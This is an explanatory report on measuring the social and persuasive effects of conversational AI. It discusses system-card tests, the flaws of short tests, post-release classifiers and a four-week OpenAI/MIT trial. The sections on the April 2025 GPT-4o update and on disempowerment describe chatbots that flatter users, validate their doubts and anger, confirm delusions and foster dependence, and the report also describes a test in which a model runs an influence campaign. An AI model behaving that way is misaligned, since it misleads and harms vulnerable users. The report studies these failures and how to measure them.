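# Measuring the social and persuasive effects of conversational AI over long use and after release

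## What short tests measure and what they can miss

Conversational AI is software that answers people in ordinary language, most often through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. People talk to it about work, but also about their marriages, health and politics, often over months. Its social effects are changes in users' loneliness, their relationships, their attachment to the AI, or how much they turn to other people for help and company. Its persuasive effects are the changes its words cause in people's attitudes, beliefs or actions.

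Pre-release evaluation tests a system before the public can use it, and post-deployment evaluation measures its behaviour or effects once people are using it. Most pre-release tests are brief. A tester sends one message or holds one conversation and scores the result. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls one uninterrupted conversation with a chatbot a session, and argues that safety research has concentrated on risks that show up at a single point in time.

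### Tests before release

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), the tests closest to social effects cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these tests, an AI model plays the user, with no human participants, and the conversation changes depending on the system's replies. The score is the share of the system's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it describes their length only as "extended conversations".

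OpenAI introduced an emotional-reliance test in an October 2025 addendum to the card for GPT-5. In this test, another AI model checks replies for content that OpenAI's policies forbid because it concerns unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 gives the reasoning version of that model a score of 0.955, against 0.785 for the same version of its predecessor. The newer model therefore complied with the policy in about 96 of 100 difficult cases. However, the test measures the model's replies and not their effect on users, who can drift away from their friends even if every reply complies.

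OpenAI's later cards follow the same pattern. The contents of the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), of 26 October, again include the simulated-user tests, along with a test called MentalHealthBench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday conversations about stress or relationships. Like the simulated-user tests, it grades the AI's replies. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), of 17 November, the dangerous capabilities that the company formally tracks are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and do not include persuasion.

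Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers harmful requests in single messages and in longer exchanges, along with suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. A separate test partly measures persuasion by having a version of the model without safeguards run an influence campaign. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears to have hit its ceiling and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

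Companies do recruit human participants when the risk is biological. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one such test from the card for Anthropic's next models, in which 16 participants worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the AI. The same card still has a section on influence campaigns.

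A long simulated conversation may run to about 20 messages, which a person could get through in an hour. That was the average in a test by Transluce, an independent evaluator, which published its results on 31 August 2026. The test included over 50,000 simulated conversations, with over a million messages in total, between users in crisis and 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay. Most evaluators test models through programming interfaces, while most consumers use apps, so a model's good score may not carry over to the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce access to study how the interfaces and apps differ.

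In academic experiments on persuasion, researchers usually recruit participants through an online panel, show each of them one message or let them hold one dialogue, and ask how far they agree with a statement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI persuaders with human ones. It found no significant overall difference, although results varied a good deal between studies. Of the 12 comparisons in the analysis, seven used a single message and five a dialogue. Only one measured behaviour. Two relied on participants' ratings of how effective the message seemed, which Hölbling and colleagues note may overestimate real persuasion. They also coded each study for its model, topic, message length and several other features, but not for the delay between message and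 measurement.

Persuasion in this literature is a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. It isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a chatbot might persuade a smoker to quit. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by inventing facts, exploiting a known weakness or concealing the aim. Researchers can't distinguish the two with an attitude scale alone, because support for a policy could rise by five points whether the AI gave sound reasons or made up a statistic. They also have to read the conversation.

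### Why a short test can err

Making a test conversation longer does not make it more like long-term use. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of a mental health problem ten times. If this happens within one conversation, the user may be curious about the topic, but if it happens over ten weekly sessions, it may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is similar. A single simulated conversation also leaves out what happens to people between sessions, such as sleep, quarrels, lost jobs and new friendships. Researchers therefore treat exposure, meaning how often and for how long a person encounters the AI behaviour under study, as a separate factor to measure or vary.

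Some effects build up slowly. Suppose a woman starts asking a chatbot for advice she used to get from her sister. One evening of this won't change the sisters' relationship, but after half a year they may hardly talk, and no single chatbot conversation would show the change.

First impressions can also reverse as novelty fades. A new user may enjoy a warm, attentive chatbot in the first week and find it repetitive by the fourth, but a test on day one would record only the enjoyment. This is one reason to compare a single conversation with repeated ones. A four-week trial made this comparison for relationship-seeking AI, which invites a social bond, for example by displaying emotion or personal interest.

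A trial of ordinary size could find no average harm and still include too few people from rare groups to show whether they were harmed. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimates that about 0.15% of users have conversations that indicate heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. If the estimates are right, a random sample of 1,000 users would contain one or two people from the first group on average, and there is about an even chance that it would contain nobody from the second. But OpenAI now counts more than one billion weekly users, so if the shares still hold, the second group includes about 700,000 people.

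The product also keeps changing after the test. OpenAI added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card on 22 September, and always-on agents called dots a week later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers another update on 7 October. New features can matter as much as new models. A chatbot that gains a memory can ask in June about the divorce a user mentioned in March, and a test without memory can't show how the user will react. The users change too, and results from adults are a poor guide to how teenagers who arrive later will respond. Even an update that passes its tests can go wrong quickly, as happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model.

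The errors described so far make a short test look too reassuring, but others make it look too alarming. A man reads a chatbot's case for a new tax and moves eight points towards it on a 100-point scale, but a month later he has moved six points back. Retention, the share of the immediate effect still measurable later, is then 25%. Persuasion experiments that followed up with participants months later have found fading, which a test that stops after the conversation cannot detect.

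Experiments may also create situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. Researchers instruct the AI to argue for a position and pay participants to listen, while a person at home may only want a recipe. If a political conversation moves opinion by five points and one user in fifty ever has such a conversation, the average across all users moves by a tenth of a point. Similarly, OpenAI states that error rates in its mental health simulations, which are among the companies' hardest safety tests, do not represent average traffic.

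How much the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate depends on how fast they fade. Suppose a weekly conversation shifts someone's view by one point each time, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next week. The total then approaches 1/(1 − *r*) points. If half survives each week, the total never exceeds two points. If nine tenths survives, it approaches ten. This calculation assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction with the same force, which tends to overstate the total. A single-session test can measure the initial shift, but estimating *r* requires at least one later measurement.

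Release schedules leave companies little time to run long tests before a model comes out. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed 69 days later. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 are 75 days apart. In both cases, a three-month trial that began on the day of release would have finished after the successor was out. Short tests therefore remain necessary, since they can catch a plainly dangerous reply before any user receives it. Slower effects have to be measured after release, or in trials of models that may be out of date by the time the results appear.

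### Four kinds of long-term effect

Mitchell and colleagues (three of the five work at Google) sort the long-term effects of chatbots into four kinds and give a reason why each effect takes time to appear.

| Kind | Effects | Why time matters |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Human-like bonds with the AI; emotional reliance that gets in the way of human relationships | Bonds strengthen as the AI remembers past conversations; social habits shift under sustained use |
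| Cognitive | Loss of skills after handing over reasoning and memory; misplaced trust in the AI | Skills decay without practice; deference grows with habit |
| Epistemic | Stronger delusions; converging political or moral views; persuasion across many sessions; drifting goals and values | Small shifts may compound, and each session alone can look harmless |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental health problems; compulsive use | Escalation is visible only across a series of sessions |

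The evidence below concerns social effects, defined above as the socio-affective kind, and persuasive effects, which belong to the epistemic kind. It excludes loss of skill, which has its own research literature, and includes clinical harm only where it bears on a study of these effects.

The taxonomy lists concerns but includes no estimate of how common each effect is. Support for its entries is also uneven. For persuasion spread over many sessions, Mitchell and colleagues cite only one work, which they list elsewhere in the paper among studies of manipulation within one session. The idea that small shifts compound is plausible, but it assumes that the shifts last long enough.

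Their practical proposals do not depend on that assumption. They ask for measures of how people's behaviour changes in response to AI, datasets that follow conversations over long periods, and training methods that consider long-run outcomes as well as the user's immediate preference. They want researchers to study AI as an intervention, much as medical trials study drugs. They see access to data as the main obstacle, because private companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term conversations.

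### How researchers isolate an effect

Suppose a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Random assignment removes this ambiguity. Researchers let chance decide who uses the chatbot and who joins a control group, which uses a different version, does some other activity, or does nothing. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce suggests that the treatment caused it. A longitudinal trial is a randomised experiment that measures the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months. Mitchell and colleagues say these trials typically last weeks, whereas some people will use these systems for years.

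For outcomes such as loneliness, researchers mostly rely on validated questionnaires, which are fixed sets of questions that earlier studies have checked in large samples to see whether the answers are consistent and measure what they are meant to. Different questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on the outcome. If people's loneliness scores have an SD of 2 points and the treatment group ends 0.2 points below the control group, the effect is 0.1 SD, which is small. With the usual bell-shaped spread of scores, the average treated person would be less lonely than about 54% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For yes-or-no outcomes such as voting, the natural unit is the percentage point. A rise from 40% to 44% is four percentage points, or a 10 percent increase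 relative to the starting rate.

People in trials do not always do what researchers ask. The intent-to-treat effect is the average difference between the assigned groups, whether or not each person received the treatment. If daily conversations reduce loneliness by one point and only 60 of 100 people in the treatment group have them, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.6 points. This understates the effect on the people who have the conversations, but it keeps the comparison fair, because people who follow instructions may differ from those who ignore them.

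Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, is harder to deal with. It biases the result when different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose 200 people are split evenly between a chatbot group and a control group, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. In each group, 50 people score 8 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10 and 50 score 4, so both averages are 6. Then 25 of the lonelier people in the chatbot group leave because they find the daily sessions tiresome. Of the 75 who remain, 25 score 8 and 50 score 4, so their average is 5.33. The control group has no daily sessions and nobody leaves it, so its average is still 6. The chatbot therefore appears to have reduced loneliness by two thirds of a point, or a third of an SD.

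Intent-to-treat analysis does not fix this by itself, since it needs final scores for the 25 who left. Researchers can pay leavers to fill in the last questionnaire. They can also calculate how much the missing scores could change the result. If all 25 had scored 0, the chatbot group would average 4; if all had scored 10, it would average 6.5. The true difference then lies between a fall of 2 points and a rise of half a point, a range that includes no effect. When a trial loses many more people from one group than from the other, readers should be wary of a headline result stated with confidence.

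A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers expect. Someone who uses a friendly chatbot for three weeks and answers a loneliness questionnaire every Friday can work out what the study is about, and may answer accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people may talk to the AI differently if they know researchers are logging their conversations. Giving both groups a chatbot and varying only how it behaves reduces the problem of demand effects, because everyone has much the same grounds for guessing, but it doesn't address any effect of being logged.

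## An update that passed its tests and was withdrawn: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT. Four days later the company started withdrawing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to affirm users' views regardless of their merit. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

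OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. Both give the company's own version of events, without the supporting test results.

### From training to withdrawal

OpenAI trains each update in two stages. The model first learns from example answers. It then writes its own replies, which are scored using several reward signals, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

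The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen the model's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

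The finished model then went through four kinds of check. It generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their preferences between paired replies and how much they used it. OpenAI's accounts don't include the number of users, the length of the test or the size of the difference between versions.

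In the fourth check, which was informal, experienced staff talked to the model, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. No release test measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, some of them jointly with the MIT Media Lab, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

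The update had good test results, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon noticed the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the results as laughable and sometimes worrying. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its own monitoring and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o altogether until February 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026)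 dates from the same month.

In its first account, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That may explain how the model became sycophantic, but not why the tests missed it. Users could see the problem in a single reply, so a short test for sycophancy would probably have caught it if OpenAI had included one. The episode is better evidence that the tests left out an important behaviour than that they were too brief. It also reveals little about lasting harm, because neither account includes measurements of changes in users' decisions or relationships, and most people had the update for only a few days.

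OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process, and the judgement of hands-on testers counts for more.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Release notes describe the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

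Some of this is visible in later releases. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the model's main advances. The emotional-reliance test that followed in October 2025 now also covers speech. In 2026, OpenAI gave its voice model GPT-Live-1 a score of 0.91 on this test, compared with 0.72 for the older voice system. A repeat of the April fault would now have to get past tests designed for it, but there are no such tests for a new kind of fault.

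### Why a popular reply can do harm

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job to sell a gadget that nobody has bought yet. If it calls the plan brilliant, he may well press thumbs-up. Six months later he finds out how the advice harmed him, but by then he has little reason to change his rating.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. For example, a new version might get 75% positive ratings, compared with 70% for the old one, but lead one user in a hundred into a bad decision. Even if all of those users changed a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, approval would fall only to 74%, which is still higher than the old version's.

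Another weakness of the April trial was that OpenAI had begun using thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training and also used them as one of the measures in the A/B test. A good result was therefore to be expected and provided little independent evidence that the model was better.

Data from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggest that users tend to approve of replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings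 than average.

Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it, but above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because these users still thought the AI was right. A company that waited for complaints would therefore hear about regretted actions far more often than about false beliefs.

Training on human preferences may not always make this worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, an AI model trained to predict which replies people will prefer and used to score replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as the answers overall. This preference model had been trained to value honesty and harmlessness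 as well as helpfulness, which may have offset a tendency to favor whatever users approve of, but it still did not reliably avoid disempowering answers. Ratings alone can't establish how flattery changes people, so other researchers have run experiments that assign participants to sycophantic chatbots.

### Counting rare problems after release

After a model is released, companies use classifiers to look for problems. A classifier is an AI system that sorts text into categories. For instance, it might label each conversation by whether the user seems emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Staff define the categories, run the classifier on a large sample of real conversations, and compare some of its labels with human judgements.

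The classifier may miss real cases, and it may flag conversations that are fine. When the condition is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases it finds. If 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%) involve unhealthy dependence, a classifier that detects 90% of real cases finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, it adds 9,990 false alarms. Only about one in twelve of the 10,890 flagged conversations is then a real case, and the raw count overstates the problem by a factor of about eleven.

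Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. They subtract the false alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

(1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

The correction gives the right answer here, but it is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. If the researchers assume a rate of 1% and the true rate is 0.9%, the classifier flags 0.989% of conversations and the corrected estimate falls below zero. To estimate a false alarm rate of about 1% with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check roughly 10,000 harmless conversations by hand.

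OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same comparison with tests for rare diseases and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported figures. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not publish the sample size, the classifier's error rates or a margin of error, so these figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

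Human judgement is also an imperfect standard: clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In OpenAI's automated test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% for an earlier GPT-5 to 97% for the updated one. The different baselines may explain some of the difference between these results. OpenAI also uses the same written guides to train its models and to track their performance, which could make automated scores improve faster than clinicians' ratings.

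Sharma and colleagues published much more about their method. They sampled 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on three forms of disempowerment potential and four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. The table gives the rates of "severe" ratings as Anthropic summarised them.

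| What the classifier rated | Example of a severe case | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on the AI for moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
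| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependency | The user says they can't get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to the AI completely | 1 in 3,900 |

The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for technical work. About 40% of conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did.

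The researchers checked the classifier against human ratings of 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe cases. It matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable for spotting broad patterns but weak support for the rarest categories. The study found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs. If the classifier had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations it processed as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 such cases, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out that error rate. Many of the wrongly rated conversations might still belong in the moderate group. The first filter may also have caused some cases to be missed, since in a separate test it removed about 12% of the conversations that should have stayed in.

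One mistake involved a category meant for users who treat the AI as their master. It also included users who made the AI call *them* master, and these formed the second-largest of the five groups in that category. Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not precise estimates.

They also found that moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. According to Anthropic, sycophantic behaviour had become less common over successive models. Both can be true if more people now bring personal problems to Claude, or if the people who rate conversations have changed. The data can't separate these explanations.

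More recent figures on sycophancy cover only conversations about personal guidance, so they can't be compared with the 2025 rates for all conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the main result: Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. After Anthropic changed its training data, the rate for relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

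Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) nor its May 2026 report on sensitive conversations gives a new estimate of emotional attachment. The company's October 2025 figures date from when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5 and had fewer users.

### Long conversations

Use after release also exposed a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages. A test made up of single questions would miss that later failure.

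By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. It then turned to warning signs spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to a later one for a limited time. In internal tests across conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many failures remained. If the 39% gain is relative, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

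The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not slower changes such as growing dependence. Anthropic reported a similar gap in its summary of the disempowerment study, writing that its safeguards worked mainly on individual exchanges and might miss patterns that develop over time.

### What transcripts leave out

If a woman who has stopped seeing her friends asks a chatbot only for recipes and help with a spreadsheet, no classifier would flag her. Sharma and colleagues' classifier marked some long roleplays about suicidal or abused characters as showing a vulnerable user, but it was unclear whether the users themselves were in distress.

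The study found signs of actual harm in very few conversations. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as probable minimums, because a user who regrets sending a message Claude drafted is counted only if they return to the same conversation and say so. They analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a person was becoming more dependent from month to month. They also had no comparison group, so they could not say how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

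Outsiders can check very little of this. The companies decide what counts as a problem, which conversations to sample and when to publish. OpenAI has warned that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and methods keep changing. Anthropic has been more open. Two of the study's four authors work elsewhere, and the classifier's instructions are public, so other researchers can apply them to conversations they collect themselves, but the 1.5 million conversations behind the published rates remain private.

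## A company and a university study the same product: OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT, a month before OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longitudinal trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial and adds an analysis of ordinary use, combined with surveys. Both studies supplement the transcripts with users' own answers.

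Earlier studies that followed chatbot users for weeks were much smaller. Those reviewed in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had between 28 and 149 participants. In one, 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks, and they liked it less as time went on.

### A trial of voices and topics

Fang and colleagues asked adults in the United States to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The final analysis covers 981 people and over 300,000 messages. Each person received a ChatGPT account set up for the study, and chance decided two features of their conversations:

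- **Form:** text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The two voice versions differed only in their written instructions, which made one distant and professional and the other warmer and more expressive.
- **Topic:** personal, non-personal or open-ended. A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on a treasured memory, and a non-personal one for help with a household budget. People in the open-ended group could talk about anything.

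Combining the three forms with the three topics gave nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot (craving it and feeling distress without it), and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life).

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of form or topic on any of the four outcomes. Small effects remain possible, because with about 327 people assigned to each form, a simple comparison of final scores would detect a true difference of 0.22 standard deviations about 80% of the time, and smaller differences less often. Adjusting for starting scores, as the researchers did, makes the comparison more sensitive.

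The first version of the paper was more favourable to voice. Fang and colleagues reported there that voice users ended the month less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long each person had used the chatbot. That adjustment can make voice look helpful when it isn't, because people with the voice versions used the chatbot for longer. Suppose people who are having a bad month use it for ten minutes a day whatever the version, while everyone else does so only if they have a voice version. Among people who use it for ten minutes, all the text users are then having a bad month, but only some of the voice users are. The voice users will look better off even if the voice did nothing for them.

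Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session or did not keep to the assigned form. The results therefore describe people who followed the instructions, and they are not intent-to-treat effects. The nine groups ended up similar in size, but different kinds of people may have left each one.

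### Did heavier use do the harm?

Participants could talk to the chatbot for longer than five minutes, and those who did ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use. They also had less contact with other people. This was true whichever group they were in. The link was modest. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and change in social contact, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change. The finding may not extend to people who use a chatbot for hours a day, because participants averaged just over five minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

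Since participants chose how long to talk, heavy use may have resulted from their troubles. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves away in the second week. She goes out less, feels lonelier and spends more time with ChatGPT. Her data would look the same if ChatGPT had made her lonely. A lasting trait such as social anxiety could also lead people both to use the chatbot more and to withdraw from others over the month. And because the scale for problematic use includes questions about excessive use, its scores would correlate with time spent even if that time did no harm.

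The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores, which deals with the simplest version of this objection. Less sociable people used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), but they also tended to become more sociable during the month. By itself, that would make heavy use look slightly beneficial, so it can't explain why heavy users saw less of other people. But the adjustment doesn't account for changes during the month, such as a friend moving away in week two. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so those starting scores already include any effect of the first few days.

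The trial also had no group that went without AI. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and saw slightly less of other people, but both changes might have happened anyway. Social life varies with the season, and people who feel unusually lonely when they join a study tend to return to their normal level. Phang and colleagues list a group without AI among the improvements they would make. This would show the average effect of being given the chatbot. To find out whether longer use does harm, researchers would also have to assign how long people use it, for instance five minutes a day for some and forty for others.

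### Three million conversations that nobody read

For the platform study, Phang and colleagues analysed over three million real conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers to check for things such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence, and self-doubt or self-worth. The system ran the more specific classifiers only when a related broad one returned a positive result, which saved computation because most conversations had little emotional content. It stored the results and discarded the text of the conversations.

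OpenAI published the classifiers' instructions, but the team had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. The analysis covered only conversations in English.

The researchers attached each answer to the user's internal account identifier, so they could follow the same person for up to three months. They also showed users a pop-up survey of 11 questions and linked the 4,076 responses to the same identifiers. People who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support, which is some evidence that the classifiers measured something real. That comparison includes only about 400 people who answered the survey and held most of their conversations in English. People who answer pop-ups may also differ from those who close them.

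The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version. It compared a random sample of voice users with a group of heavy users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on any one day was counted as a heavy user. Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

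These proportions can't be applied to all ChatGPT users, because the researchers picked the heaviest voice users. But if effects are as concentrated as emotional use, the trial had no realistic chance of detecting them, because an effect of one SD on one user in a hundred moves the overall average by only 0.01 SD.

Over time, most heavy users had emotional conversations less often or about as often as before, while a small group had them more often. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives was responsible.

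The two studies also differ on voice. On the platform, most of the classifiers returned positive results three to ten times as often for voice conversations as for text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. Phang and colleagues' explanation is that people who want an emotional exchange tend to choose voice. Random assignment removes this self-selection, which might lead an analyst with only the logs to conclude that talking aloud makes people emotional.

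### Who people would confide in

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome from the same 28-day trial with OpenAI. The ethics approval and the 981 participants are the same, so the paper does not replicate the earlier results. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues. They could pick more than one answer, including a chatbot and another person.

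| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a person, day 1 | Chose a person, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preferences for AI rose in the personal and open-ended groups and hardly changed in the non-personal group. The personal group's preferences also shifted away from people significantly more than the non-personal group's did. The open-ended group's shift was smaller and not significantly different from the non-personal group's. Because topics were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence of cause than the finding about heavy use. A month of personal conversations changed whom people said they would turn to but had no detectable effect on how much contact they had with others.

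But the personal group was already 11 percentage points more favourable to AI than the non-personal group on day 1, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of over 300. Selective attrition could explain it. The researchers excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks and 535 for missing the first or last survey, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out if assigned to do so every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but those who stayed may have differed in other ways. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect).

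The same paper includes two short experiments, with 851 and 850 participants. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Those who preferred an AI and got one rated the conversation highest. Those who preferred a person but got an AI rated it about the same as others rated a human listener, though they were somewhat more satisfied. An AI model that scored the transcripts found the chatbot equally empathetic whether or not participants had preferred an AI, so the difference seems to lie in how they experienced its replies.

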